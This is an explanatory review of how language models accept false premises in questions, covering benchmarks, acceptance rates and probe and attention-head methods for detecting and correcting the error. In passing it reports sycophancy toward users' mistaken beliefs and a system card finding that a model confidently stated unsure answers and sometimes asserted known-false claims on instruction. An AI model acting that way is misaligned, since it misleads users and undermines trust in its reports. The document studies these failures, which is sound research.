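# Detecting and correcting false premises inside language models: probes and attention-head interventions

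## False premises and the parts of a model that process them

A false premise is an untrue factual assumption built into a question or request. Large language models often answer as if the assumption were true, even when they give the right fact if asked directly. For example, a model may correctly answer "1921" when asked which year's Nobel Prize in Physics Albert Einstein won. But when asked "Albert Einstein was awarded the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics for what reason?", the same model may explain what he did to earn the 1920 prize. The explanation may be otherwise correct, which makes the wrong year easy to miss.

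The example is a constructed test item from *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, by Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024). They kept only facts that Llama-2-13B, an openly released model from Meta, could already state, so it answered 100% of their direct questions correctly. They found that it answered only 24.3% of the matching false-premise questions correctly.

A model accepts a premise when it answers as if the premise were true, and contests it when it tells the user that the premise is false. Two lines of research try to make models contest more false premises by working on their internals. One trains probes, small classifiers that predict from the model's internal activations whether a premise is false. The other looks for the components through which a false premise misleads the model, and reduces their influence. Both need sound questions, whose premises are all true, as a control to check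 that the model does not contest true premises too.

### False premises, asserted opinions and unanswerable questions

A presupposition is an assumption built into a sentence that the speaker treats as already agreed. It remains when the sentence is negated. "Did the audience applaud after Lars Klingbeil gave a speech at the CDU party conference?" and "Did the audience not applaud?" both take for granted that Klingbeil, who belongs to the rival SPD, gave the speech. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025), from which this example is adapted, cites earlier research in which presuppositions often persuaded people better than direct assertions did. Listeners tend to accept a presupposition if it is plausible. Few people who hear "I have to take my dog to the vet" question whether the speaker has a dog, but they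 might if the animal were a penguin.

Questions with false premises are common. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and found a false presupposition in roughly a quarter of them. One example is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", which wrongly assumes that power plants store current.

A user who writes "I'm fairly sure Einstein won in 1920; what year was it?" states a mistaken belief and asks about it directly. A model is sycophantic if it replies "1920" to agree with the user when it would otherwise give a different year as correct. In the original question, the user offers no opinion about the year and asks about something else, so the model may accept the error simply because nothing prompted it to check. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both images and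 text on conversations in which the user misidentifies something, such as by calling a train a bus. They do not equate accepting the error with sycophancy, since a model may also have missed the error or answered the question it thought the user meant.

A question can be unanswerable even when its assumptions are true. One example is "What did Einstein dream about on the night before he heard of the prize?" No record contains the answer, so a good reply says that it is unknown. Yu and colleagues argue that a false-premise question, by contrast, does have a good answer, which is to name the false assumption and correct it.

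A finding about one of these cases may not hold for another. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared two kinds of open assertion that endorsed the same wrong answer, one credited to a "verified source" and the other to a user claiming expertise. In Qwen3.5-27B, erasing the internal pattern that accompanies a source's endorsement cut agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 percentage points, but agreement with wrong users by only 16.8. Erasing the pattern for users cut agreement with wrong users by 41.6 points and with wrong sources by 10.8. Two other model families showed the same split, but in another, OLMo-2, Kumar and Chopra could not separate the effects. Since even two kinds of open assertion can differ this much, a method that reduces sycophancy may not work on hidden assumptions and needs to be tested on them separately.

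Results on unanswerable questions are an equally unreliable guide to false premises. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a near-perfect separation between answerable and unanswerable questions, but most of it was specific to one benchmark, whose unanswerable questions differ from the rest in genre and vocabulary. The Einstein question reads like any quiz question, so a detector that has learned to recognize speculative vocabulary would miss it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) accordingly treats false-premise questions as a boundary case, outside its core set of unanswerable questions.

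How a prompt phrases a falsehood also affects whether a model answers correctly. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a test of Minerva-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 25 facts, each framed in five ways. The model answered wrongly on 18 facts when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, and on 3 of the same 25 under another framing.

### How often current models accept false premises

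In tests from 2025 and 2026, language models left anywhere from about one in six to nearly all false premises unchallenged. Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 German prompts, each falsely placing a politician at a rival party's conference, and chose falsehoods so blatant that they expected any informed person to object. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They turned about 13,000 claims into queries that presuppose the claim to five degrees, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, used 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of items such as films and books. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) uses 110 questions, on topics such as the properties of nonexistent entities,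 to test a small model that runs on users' own devices. Anthropic also runs its own false-premise test, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the company's published results for its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives the rates.

| Test | Model | False premises not contested |
|---|---|---|
| Sieker and colleagues | GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 84.5% |
| | Mistral-7B | 97.6% |
| Sathyanathan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning on | 26.3% |
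| | GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 31.7% |
| | GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 41.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 40.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% |
| *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* | On-device model | 69.1% |
| *Honesty & Hallucinations* | Claude Mythos Preview | 20.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because each test counts something different. The figures for not contesting a premise include vague replies. Llama-3-8B openly accepted 50.0% of the false presuppositions and gave an imprecise answer to another 34.4%. Chen and colleagues count missing information, as well as false facts, as a faulty premise. The averages from Sathyanathan and colleagues include neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, and this makes the models look better. With the most demanding wording,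 reasoning models failed to challenge 37–70% of false claims. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2–11%.

Correction rates also depend on the kind of error. Across the 20 models that Ma and colleagues tested, the average rate was about 0.56 when the user misnamed an object, 0.41 for a wrong attribute such as colour, and 0.15 for a wrong location. The on-device model's acceptance rate was 42.7 points higher than that of a comparable small Gemma model and 56.4 points higher than that of a Llama one, so small size alone does not explain a high rate. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable control questions, so its difficulty was specific to detecting that something was wrong.

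Some developers have made progress. BullshitBench tests models with questions that, as Arena describes them, arrange real terminology into legitimate-looking nonsense. Before late 2025, most models accepted at least half of these prompts. Claude models then began to push back more than 70% of the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. However, detecting nonsense is a different task from detecting a plausible wrong date, and none of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

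### Why not simply ask the model?

If a model can state the right year, having it check the premise before it answers can help. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), from the University of Washington and five other institutions, placed false statements inside requests for study resources or academic papers. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, pushed back in 65.3% of replies, and most did so more often when the user asked outright whether the statement was true. Starting the reply with "Wait a minute" also raised the rate but caused some false alarms. However, the users in these prompts state the falsehood openly, so the model does not have to infer which claim to check.

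Checking a question for false premises requires first identifying the claims it assumes. The Einstein question assumes that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, that it was for physics and that it was the 1920 one, and only the year is wrong. Asking a model in general terms whether a question's premises hold separates sound questions from false-premise ones only weakly. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Qwen2.5-7B's mean premise-check score was 0.93 for sound Reddit questions and 0.84 for false-premise ones. A model's confidence in its answer was even less useful, separating the two groups little better than chance across five models.

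A model's internals may contain information that its reply doesn't show. For 25 of Minerva-7B's 29 wrong answers, the true answer could be read from its intermediate layers. This is a small sample from one modest model, but larger models' outputs also sometimes differ from what they represent internally. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, testers found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes asserts claims it knows to be false when a developer instructs it to and the harm seems low.

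Anthropic can monitor the activations of its own Claude Mythos 5 for awareness that the model does not put into words, but outsiders who use a closed model over the internet see only its text. Kumar and Chopra therefore tested GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from the outside and ran their internal experiments only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the evidence on probes and heads also comes from open-weight models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and it may not carry over to the largest systems.

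### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Einstein question becomes something like "Albert", "Einstein", "was", "awarded" and so on, with "1920" as one token or several. For each token the model holds a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands long, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at a token's position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it:

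x_l = x_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

Here x_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is what the layer's attention heads add, and m_l is what its multilayer perceptron adds. The perceptron works on each position separately, and many researchers think it stores much of the model's factual knowledge. For example, if vectors had only two numbers, a position that entered a layer as (1, 0) and received (0, 2) from attention and (1, −1) from the perceptron would leave it as (2, 1). After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from those with high scores. Activations are all the numbers the model computes along the way.

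An attention head moves information from some token positions to others. Each layer has several heads (Llama-2-7B has 32 in each of its 32 layers), and their outputs sum to a_l:

a_l = Σ_h A^h (x_(l-1) W_V^h) W_O^h

The table A^h holds the head's attention weights. For each position, these are the shares the head takes from that position and from each earlier one, and they add up to 1. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from the receiving position with a "key" vector from each position it can draw on, and a closer match gives a larger share. The matrices W_V^h and W_O^h determine what the head copies and in what form it writes the result. If a head at the final question mark takes 0.7 from "1920" and 0.3 from "Einstein", what it adds there will mostly concern the year. Yuan and colleagues use the term "false premise heads" for a small set of heads that, according to their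 evidence, disturb recall of the true fact when a question states a false one.

### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe classifies the question as having a false premise. The simplest version uses a difference of means as its weights, subtracting the average activation vector for sound questions from the average for false-premise questions. If false-premise questions average (2, 1) at some layer and sound ones average (0, 1), the weights are (2, 0), so only the first number affects the score. A new question at (1.8, 0.5) scores 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. The threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two averages, which is 2, so the probe flags the question.

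Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If three false-premise questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the false-premise question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The near-chance result for answer confidence in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* was an AUROC of 0.50–0.58. Yuan and colleagues reported a value above 0.9 for an uncertainty measure on Llama-2-13B, but they were predicting which false-premise questions the model would get wrong, and their best measure requires already knowing the correct answer, because it first sorts sampled answers into correct and incorrect.

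A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but researchers have to interfere with a component to learn whether it affects the reply. Ablation does this by setting the component's contribution to zero or to its average value. If two heads add (0, 3) and (0, −1), zeroing the first changes their sum from (0, 2) to (0, −1). If the model then disputes the 1920 date, the first head was helping to cause the error.

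Activation patching replaces a head's value with its value from another run. Yuan and colleagues run the model once on the original question and once with "XX" in place of the false year. They then run the original question again, giving one head its value from the "XX" run and holding all other heads at their original values. If the score of the true answer rises from, say, 2 to 3, the false year had lowered that score by one point through that head.

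Steering adds a chosen vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the model's activations h as it runs: h' = h + αv. For example, adding (1, 0) at strength 3 moves (2, 1) to (5, 1). Researchers can also remove a direction. Removing the component of (2, 1) along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). When Kumar and Chopra added their "authority" direction to prompts that mentioned no source, OLMo-3.1-32B switched to the wrong answer on up to 58.8% of the questions it had answered correctly. In Gemma-4, the corresponding direction tracked whether a prompt contained an endorsement, but adding it did not reliably change the answers.

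## Choosing questions whose false premise the model can recognise

A model that explains why Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize may have learned the right year and failed to use it, or it may never have learned the year. Its reply can look the same either way. If it never learned the year, its activations hold no correct year to contrast with 1920, so a probe has no internal knowledge to detect, and restraining attention heads can't supply the fact. A fair test of either method must therefore first separate cases where the model lacks the fact from cases where it knows the fact but accepts the false premise.

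In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) made this separation for ordinary trivia questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and five answers sampled with some randomness. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong, and set aside the rest. They then changed the prompt, for example by putting a few wrongly answered questions before the real one. Under the changed prompts, the models got 4–24% of the known facts wrong. Adding an instruction to be entirely factual corrected 9–51% of a sample of these errors, but only about 1–3% of errors on unknown facts.

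### Building questions from facts the model can state

Yuan and colleagues apply a similar filter before they write any false-premise questions. They start from Wikidata, a public database whose facts can be written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Albert Einstein, was awarded, the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921). Their pipeline has three steps:

1. Ask the model a direct question that contains only the subject and the relation, and keep the triple if the object appears in the answer.
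2. Replace the object with a wrong one, so that 1921 becomes 1920.
3. Put the corrupted triple into a fixed template, such as "X was awarded Y for what specific reason?"

They built two datasets this way, Prize (who won what) and Movie (when films came out). Each dataset has four question templates, so every fact that passes the filter yields four questions. Because the filter depends on the model, each dataset has one version for Llama-2-chat 7B and another for 13B.

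| Dataset | Model | Candidate facts | Facts kept | False-premise questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | 7B | 950 | 237 | 948 | 14.4% |
| Prize | 13B | 950 | 457 | 1,828 | 4.8% |
| Movie | 7B | 5,509 | 1,001 | 4,004 | 46.5% |
| Movie | 13B | 5,509 | 1,001 | 4,004 | 24.3% |

The 7B model could state only a quarter of the prize facts, so without the filter most of its Prize questions would have tested for missing knowledge rather than susceptibility to false premises. But the filter also makes the two models hard to compare. The 13B model scores lower on Prize, but its questions cover at least 220 facts that the 7B model failed to state. Comparing how well the models resist false premises would require using only facts that both can state.

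For the 13B model on Movie, the filter guarantees the 100% on direct questions, so only the 24.3% is a finding. That figure averages four templates with very different scores. The model scored 52.1% and 42.1% on the two templates with the phrase "released in", but 2.3% and 0.8% on the two that use the year to describe the film, as in "Who are the main characters in the 1949 film All About Eve?"

A single direct question is also a lenient check, because a model that is only guessing between two years would pass it half the time. The same model would answer six independent questions correctly only about once in 64 attempts.

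Yes/no questions are even less reliable. In *KG-FPQ*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) checked models' knowledge with questions of the form "Did John Lennon die in New York City?", asking each three times and taking the majority answer. Llama-2-13B-chat scored far below chance on these questions, whose premises are true. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues suspect that some models simply favour one answer, which for this model would be "no". With that bias, the filter discards many facts the model has learned, and the model then gets undeserved credit on yes/no questions with false premises, where "no" is always correct. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) guards against this by pairing each true statement with a false twin and keeping the pair only if the model judges both correctly, so a model that always says "no" would fail every pair.

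### Scoring answers by looking for the true fact

Yuan and colleagues count an answer to a false-premise question as correct if the true object appears anywhere in it. This is cheap to apply to thousands of answers, and it handles a plain correction such as "released in 1993, not 1992" well. But an answer can mention the true year without contesting the false one, or contest the false year without giving the true one. Here are two invented answers to one of their questions, "Why was the film Dazed and Confused released in 1992?":

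- "The studio released it in 1992 so that it could build an audience before the video came out in 1993." This accepts the premise, but it passes because it contains "1993".
- "The film didn't come out in 1992, so I can't give a reason for that." This contests the premise, but it fails because it never mentions 1993.

The rule may also explain part of the gap between templates. An answer about why a film came out in a certain year is likely to mention several dates, and one of them may be the true year by accident. An accidental match is less likely in a list of characters. Several of the sample answers that Yuan and colleagues print break off mid-sentence, apparently at a length limit, so the rule would miss a correction that came later.

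*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* compares a similar text-matching check with human judgement. In one experiment on Minerva-7B, the true name appeared in 13 of 25 replies, but annotators counted only 11 as corrected. Some replies named the right person or thing and still said something false. The two annotators agreed on 84% of their yes-or-no verdicts, so the human labels are imperfect too.

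Another option is to train a model to judge the answers. Zhu and colleagues trained one on about 28,000 labelled answers, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of a test set of 6,300. That is accurate enough to detect a large effect, but a repair's gain of only a few points could be hard to distinguish from the judge's errors.

### What CREPE and SelfAware can test

The template questions cover only prizes and films, and in the examples Yuan and colleagues give, the false year is always one year off. The choice of falsehood affects the results. In yes/no questions about art from Zhu and colleagues, ten models averaged 70% when the false object was of the same kind as the true one and was linked to the subject in some other way, as Liverpool is to Lennon, and 88% when it was unrelated and of a different kind, such as the *Mona Lisa*.

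CREPE's questions are much more varied because they come from Reddit users. Yu and colleagues had annotators mark a question as having a false presupposition if the most upvoted comment under it identified one. Two annotators labelled each question, and a third resolved disagreements.

Many of these errors would be hard to produce by corrupting a triple. One user asks why, in today's high-tech world, we can't reproduce Roman concrete or Damascus steel. The question assumes that technology is the obstacle, but according to the comment, the recipes were lost. In a sample of 50 false presuppositions, 22% were mistaken about a link between facts, as in this example, and another 22% were mistaken about a property of something.

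CREPE can therefore test whether a detector finds the mistakes people make, with sound questions from the same forum as a control. It has no direct questions to check whether a model knows the relevant fact, so it can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the fact from one that knows it but accepts the false premise anyway. If a probe misses a false premise in CREPE, the model may lack the fact, the probe may be weak, or the label may be debatable. Annotators disagreed, for instance, about "How do executives hold board of director positions at multiple fortune 500 companies?", since it is unclear whether the user assumes that board members run a company day to day. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) notes that CREPE mostly covers scientific and technical topics, so results on it may not carry over to history or sport.

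*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports near-perfect separation on the SelfAware benchmark. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced SelfAware in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* They collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all considered unanswerable. They added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing question-answering datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

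Most of the unanswerable questions ask for speculation, personal taste or philosophy. "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" has no known answer, but it doesn't rest on a false premise. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that sorting such questions by type is mainly reading comprehension and doesn't require a model to assess its own knowledge.

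SelfAware also doesn't check which questions a model can answer. Yin and colleagues inferred that models could answer the answerable questions because Wikipedia contains the answers. But GPT-4 answered only 42.6% of them correctly, and the five smaller models in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* answered 28–42% correctly. "Answerable" here means that someone could answer the question, not necessarily the model. SelfAware can test whether a detector spots questions with no settled answer, but a high score on it is little evidence that the detector can spot a false premise.

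### The minimum a test set needs

Each false-premise question needs a matching sound question that differs only in the disputed fact, such as the Einstein question with 1921 in place of 1920. Zhu and colleagues write one sound question and six matching false-premise questions for each fact. Yuan and colleagues' main datasets contain no sound questions, so they can't be used to test whether a method also makes a model dispute true premises.

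In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) gave Llama-3-8B individual presuppositions to check without reference documents. It rejected 96.0% of the false ones but accepted only 22.7% of the true ones. They also labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found false presuppositions in about 13%. If 13% of the premises it checked were false, Llama-3-8B would be right 0.13 × 96.0 + 0.87 × 22.7 = 32% of the time, while a checker that approved everything would be right 87% of the time. An evaluation should therefore report accuracy on true and false premises separately, because a single average depends heavily on how common false premises are.

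The set also needs several phrasings of each fact, including at least one used only in the final test. Otherwise a probe may learn to recognise one template, and a repair may work only for the wording researchers used to develop it.

The facts used to test a probe must also stay out of its training data. Each film in the Movie set has four questions, so if a researcher split the 4,004 questions at random into training and test halves, about seven in eight films would appear in both. The probe could then score well by memorizing which film goes with which false year. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* avoids this by training its probe on 64 facts that do not appear in the benchmark. Each fact is phrased five ways, with a true and a false version of each phrasing, for a total of 640 training items.

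Finally, researchers need to check what each model they test knows when asked directly, preferably with open questions and several sampled answers. They can't reuse another model's list, because Simhi and colleagues found that models differ both in what they know and in which known facts they get wrong. The facts a model fails to state are worth keeping as a separate group. If a probe flags false premises about these facts as well as it does for known facts, it is probably relying on something other than the model's knowledge of the right answer.

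## Training a probe to read whether a premise is false

Once researchers have a set of matched false-premise and sound questions, they can train a probe on it in five steps:

1. Run each labelled question through the model.
2. Record one activation vector per question, from a chosen layer and token.
3. Use most of the questions to fit a probe.
4. Use some of the remaining questions to set the probe's threshold.
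5. Test the probe on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

Fitting a probe doesn't change the model and takes little computing time. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted one to 10,000 stored activations in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. They spent most of their computing time running the models to collect the activations.

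The labels determine what the probe learns. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues labelled trivia questions by whether the model went on to answer them correctly, so their probe predicts wrong answers of any kind. A false-premise probe needs questions labelled 1 if the premise is false and 0 if it is true. Even then, the probe could score well by detecting that the model is about to contest the premise. Researchers can check for this by reporting its score separately on the false premises that the model accepts, which are also where a warning would be useful.

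### Which token and which layer

A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at a token reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "Albert Einstein was awarded the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics for what reason?", the model has not yet processed "Nobel Prize" when it reaches "1920", so its activations there can't show that the date is wrong for the prize. In "Why was the film Dazed and Confused released in 1992?", the film's name comes first, so the mismatch could show up at "1992". To probe at the false token, researchers also need to know which token is false. They know this for questions they built from a template, but not for questions that users write.

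Taking the vector at the last token of the prompt avoids both problems. By then the model has processed the whole question but has not started to reply. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, adds that no generated text has influenced this vector yet, and that in the final layer it is one step away from the scores for the first token of the answer. In a chat model, the last prompt token is usually one of the formatting tokens that mark where the model's turn begins, not the question mark.

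Researchers read later tokens when they want to judge a finished answer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) recommends reading the last token of the first generated sentence rather than the last token of the whole reply, because the answer often appears early. But by that point the model may already have accepted the false premise.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that probes did poorly in early layers and stopped improving around the middle of the network. The best layer also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei trained probes to predict whether the model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, and these kept improving up to the last layer. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a probe for false premises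 in Minerva-7B was most accurate at layer 10 of 32 and less accurate in later layers. One possible explanation, which two small models are not enough to establish, is that middle layers combine the parts of the question while the last layers mostly prepare the wording of the reply.

Picking the layer with the best test score makes a probe look better than it is, because in a model with 32 layers, one may score well by luck. Researchers usually avoid this with cross-validation. They split the training questions into, say, five parts, train the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring once. They pick the layer with the best average score and only then test the probe on fresh questions. All versions of a fact have to stay in the same part, just as they have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test questions.

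### From average activations to a decision

The difference-of-means probe needs two formulas, one for its direction and one for its score. If h is the activation vector for one question, μ_F is the average of h over the false-premise training questions and μ_S is the average over the sound ones, the probe's direction is:

v = μ_F − μ_S

To score a new question, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use the midpoint of the two averages, m = (μ_F + μ_S)/2, as the zero point:

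s(h) = (h − m) · v / ‖v‖

The dot product measures how far the question lies from the midpoint along v, and dividing by ‖v‖, the length of v, keeps the distance between the averages from affecting the scale. The score is positive when the question is closer to the false-premise average and negative when it is closer to the sound-premise average.

This example uses invented numbers and two-entry vectors. Three false-premise training questions give the vectors (4, 3), (6, 3) and (5, 6), and three sound ones give (1, 1), (2, −1) and (3, 0).

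- The averages are μ_F = (5, 4) and μ_S = (2, 0).
- The direction is v = (3, 4), whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The midpoint is m = (3.5, 2).

A new question at (4.5, 2.5) is (1, 0.5) away from the midpoint, so it scores (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 1. The matching question with a true premise, at (2.5, 1.5), scores −1. With a threshold of zero, the probe flags only the first question.

Researchers usually choose the threshold using a separate group of questions, because zero is not always best. Suppose four false-premise questions in this group score 2.1, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, and four sound ones score 0.6, −0.5, −1.0 and −2.0. A threshold of zero catches three of the four false premises and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to −0.4 catches all four and still raises only one false alarm.

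The right threshold also depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues found false premises in 13% of the questions in their sample of real chatbot conversations. At that rate, a probe that catches 80% of false premises and wrongly flags 20% of sound questions would flag 104 questions correctly and 174 wrongly out of every 1,000. A threshold chosen on a test set where half the questions have false premises can therefore produce far too many false alarms in practice.

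### Logistic regression and other ways to fit a probe

Logistic regression, the main alternative, estimates the probability that a premise is false:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for false-premise questions and close to 0 for sound ones. The difference of means uses only the two groups' averages, whereas logistic regression also accounts for how individual questions vary around them. For example, if one entry in the vector differs between the groups on average but also varies widely with the topic, logistic regression can give it less weight.

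The same flexibility can make logistic regression unreliable. With 4,096 entries per vector and only 800 training questions, some set of weights will almost certainly separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore restrict the weights or shorten the vectors. Kazei reduced 2,048 entries to the 16 combinations that varied most across the training questions, and left the test questions out of this step so that no information about them would leak into the probe.

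The two methods can produce quite different directions from the same data. In Kazei's comparison of refusals with wrong answers, the two directions were 63° apart (0° means identical and 90° means nothing in common). A probe that scores well therefore hasn't necessarily found the only direction, or the most important one, for the property it detects.

A third option is to remove irrelevant variation before comparing the averages. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* does this for impossible maths and coding problems, such as dividing by zero. It finds the 100 directions along which solvable problems differ most, which mainly reflect topic and format, and removes them from every vector. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, this raised the average AUROC of a difference-of-means direction from 0.907 to 0.939.

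These methods may not need a large training set. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 questions, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on the full set of 48,540. But they were predicting wrong answers to trivia questions, and a subtler property may need more examples.

### Early evidence from unanswerable questions

False-premise probes build on earlier work on a different problem, answering questions from a passage that may not contain the answer. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether models register that the answer is missing even when they make one up. The study covered Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion) on three benchmarks. For the Natural Questions benchmark, the researchers created unanswerable cases by pairing a real search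 query with a similar but unhelpful paragraph from the same article.

For each model and benchmark, the researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. The probe read the final layer at the first generated token. They compared the probe's predictions with the model's own replies, counting any attempt at an answer as a prediction that the question was answerable. They also tried a prompt that told the model what to reply if the question had no answer.

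They measured performance by F1, which combines recall (the share of unanswerable questions that are flagged) and precision (the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table shows the range of F1 scores across the three models, where 100 is perfect.

| Benchmark | Model's replies | Replies with a hint | Probe on final layer | Probe on first layer |
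|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3–46.3 | 85.4–92.3 | 82.8–90.4 | 39.4–48.4 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7–21.8 | 83.9–85.6 | 85.5–87.3 | 23.0–42.2 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8–17.1 | 54.1–74.7 | 75.5–78.3 | 15.1–47.4 |

The models' outputs rarely indicated that an answer was missing, although a probe could detect this from their activations. The probe performed poorly on the first layer, which represents the token before the model has combined it with the passage and question. This suggests that the final-layer signal comes from the model's processing of the text.

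But the hint closed most of the gap. On SQuAD 2.0, all three models did slightly better with a hint than the probe did without one. The probe kept a clear lead only on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Much of the original failure may therefore have come from a prompt that didn't indicate that declining was acceptable. The hint also lowered performance on answerable questions by an average of about 8%.

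Slobodkin and colleagues then tested whether the signal affects replies. In Flan-UL2, they changed the first token's activations just enough that no linear probe could recover answerability from them. On SQuAD 2.0, the F1 of the model's replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model seemed to be using some of this information. Exact matches on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the change was not completely selective.

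### Choosing a direction by its effect on the model

A probe that works on one dataset may fail on another. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tried to find a direction that transfers better. They used two models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and four datasets of passages and questions. The datasets were the three above and RepLiQA, whose passages describe invented people and events so that models can't answer from memory. Each dataset supplied 1,200 questions for training, 800 for development and 2,000 for testing, and half the questions in each split were unanswerable.

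They first computed a difference-of-means direction for every layer and for each of several formatting tokens after the prompt. This produced a large set of candidates. Instead of choosing the one that classified questions best, they chose the one that did most to make the model abstain. Their prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer, and both models begin that word with the token "un". They added each candidate direction to the model's activations and measured the probability p of "un" as the next token. The steering score is the average over the K development questions of:

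log p − log(1 − p)

This is the log-odds of "un" against every other token. If a candidate gives "un" a probability of 0.2, the score for that question is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. A probability of 0.9 gives about 2.2.

The best directions came from near the middle of each model. For Llama, the best was always at layer 16 of 32, at the last token before the reply. For Gemma, it was at layer 26 or 27 of 48. The probe classifies a new question by taking the dot product of its activations with the chosen direction, scaled to length 1, and comparing the result with a threshold. The threshold was set at the point that came closest to catching every unanswerable question with no false alarms.

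They compared the direction with a logistic-regression classifier modelled on the one from Slobodkin and colleagues. On the dataset it was trained on, the classifier was slightly better, with an average recall of about 87% on unanswerable questions, against 82–84% for the direction. On other datasets, the classifier's recall fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points and the direction's by 7.4.

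Recall alone overstates how well the direction worked, because a detector that flags every question has perfect recall. When Lavi and colleagues applied the Llama direction from SQuAD to MuSiQue, it caught 97.9% of unanswerable questions but also flagged 83.6% of answerable ones. The Llama direction from MuSiQue, applied to SQuAD, caught only 18.5% of unanswerable questions and flagged almost no answerable ones. Macro-averaged F1 accounts for both kinds of error by averaging the F1 for unanswerable questions with the F1 for answerable ones. The off-dataset rows below average Lavi and colleagues' published scores over the 12 pairings in which the training and test datasets differ.

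| Macro-averaged F1 | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, classifier | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| Same dataset, direction | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Other datasets, classifier | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| Other datasets, direction with original threshold | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Other datasets, direction with new threshold | 81.8 | 79.2 |

With its original threshold, the direction beats the classifier on new datasets by only three or four points. Most of the improvement comes from resetting the threshold for each new dataset. In the SQuAD-to-MuSiQue case, a new threshold lowered recall to 76.7% but reduced false alarms from 83.6% to 22.8%. The direction still separated the two groups well, but the old threshold was in the wrong place.

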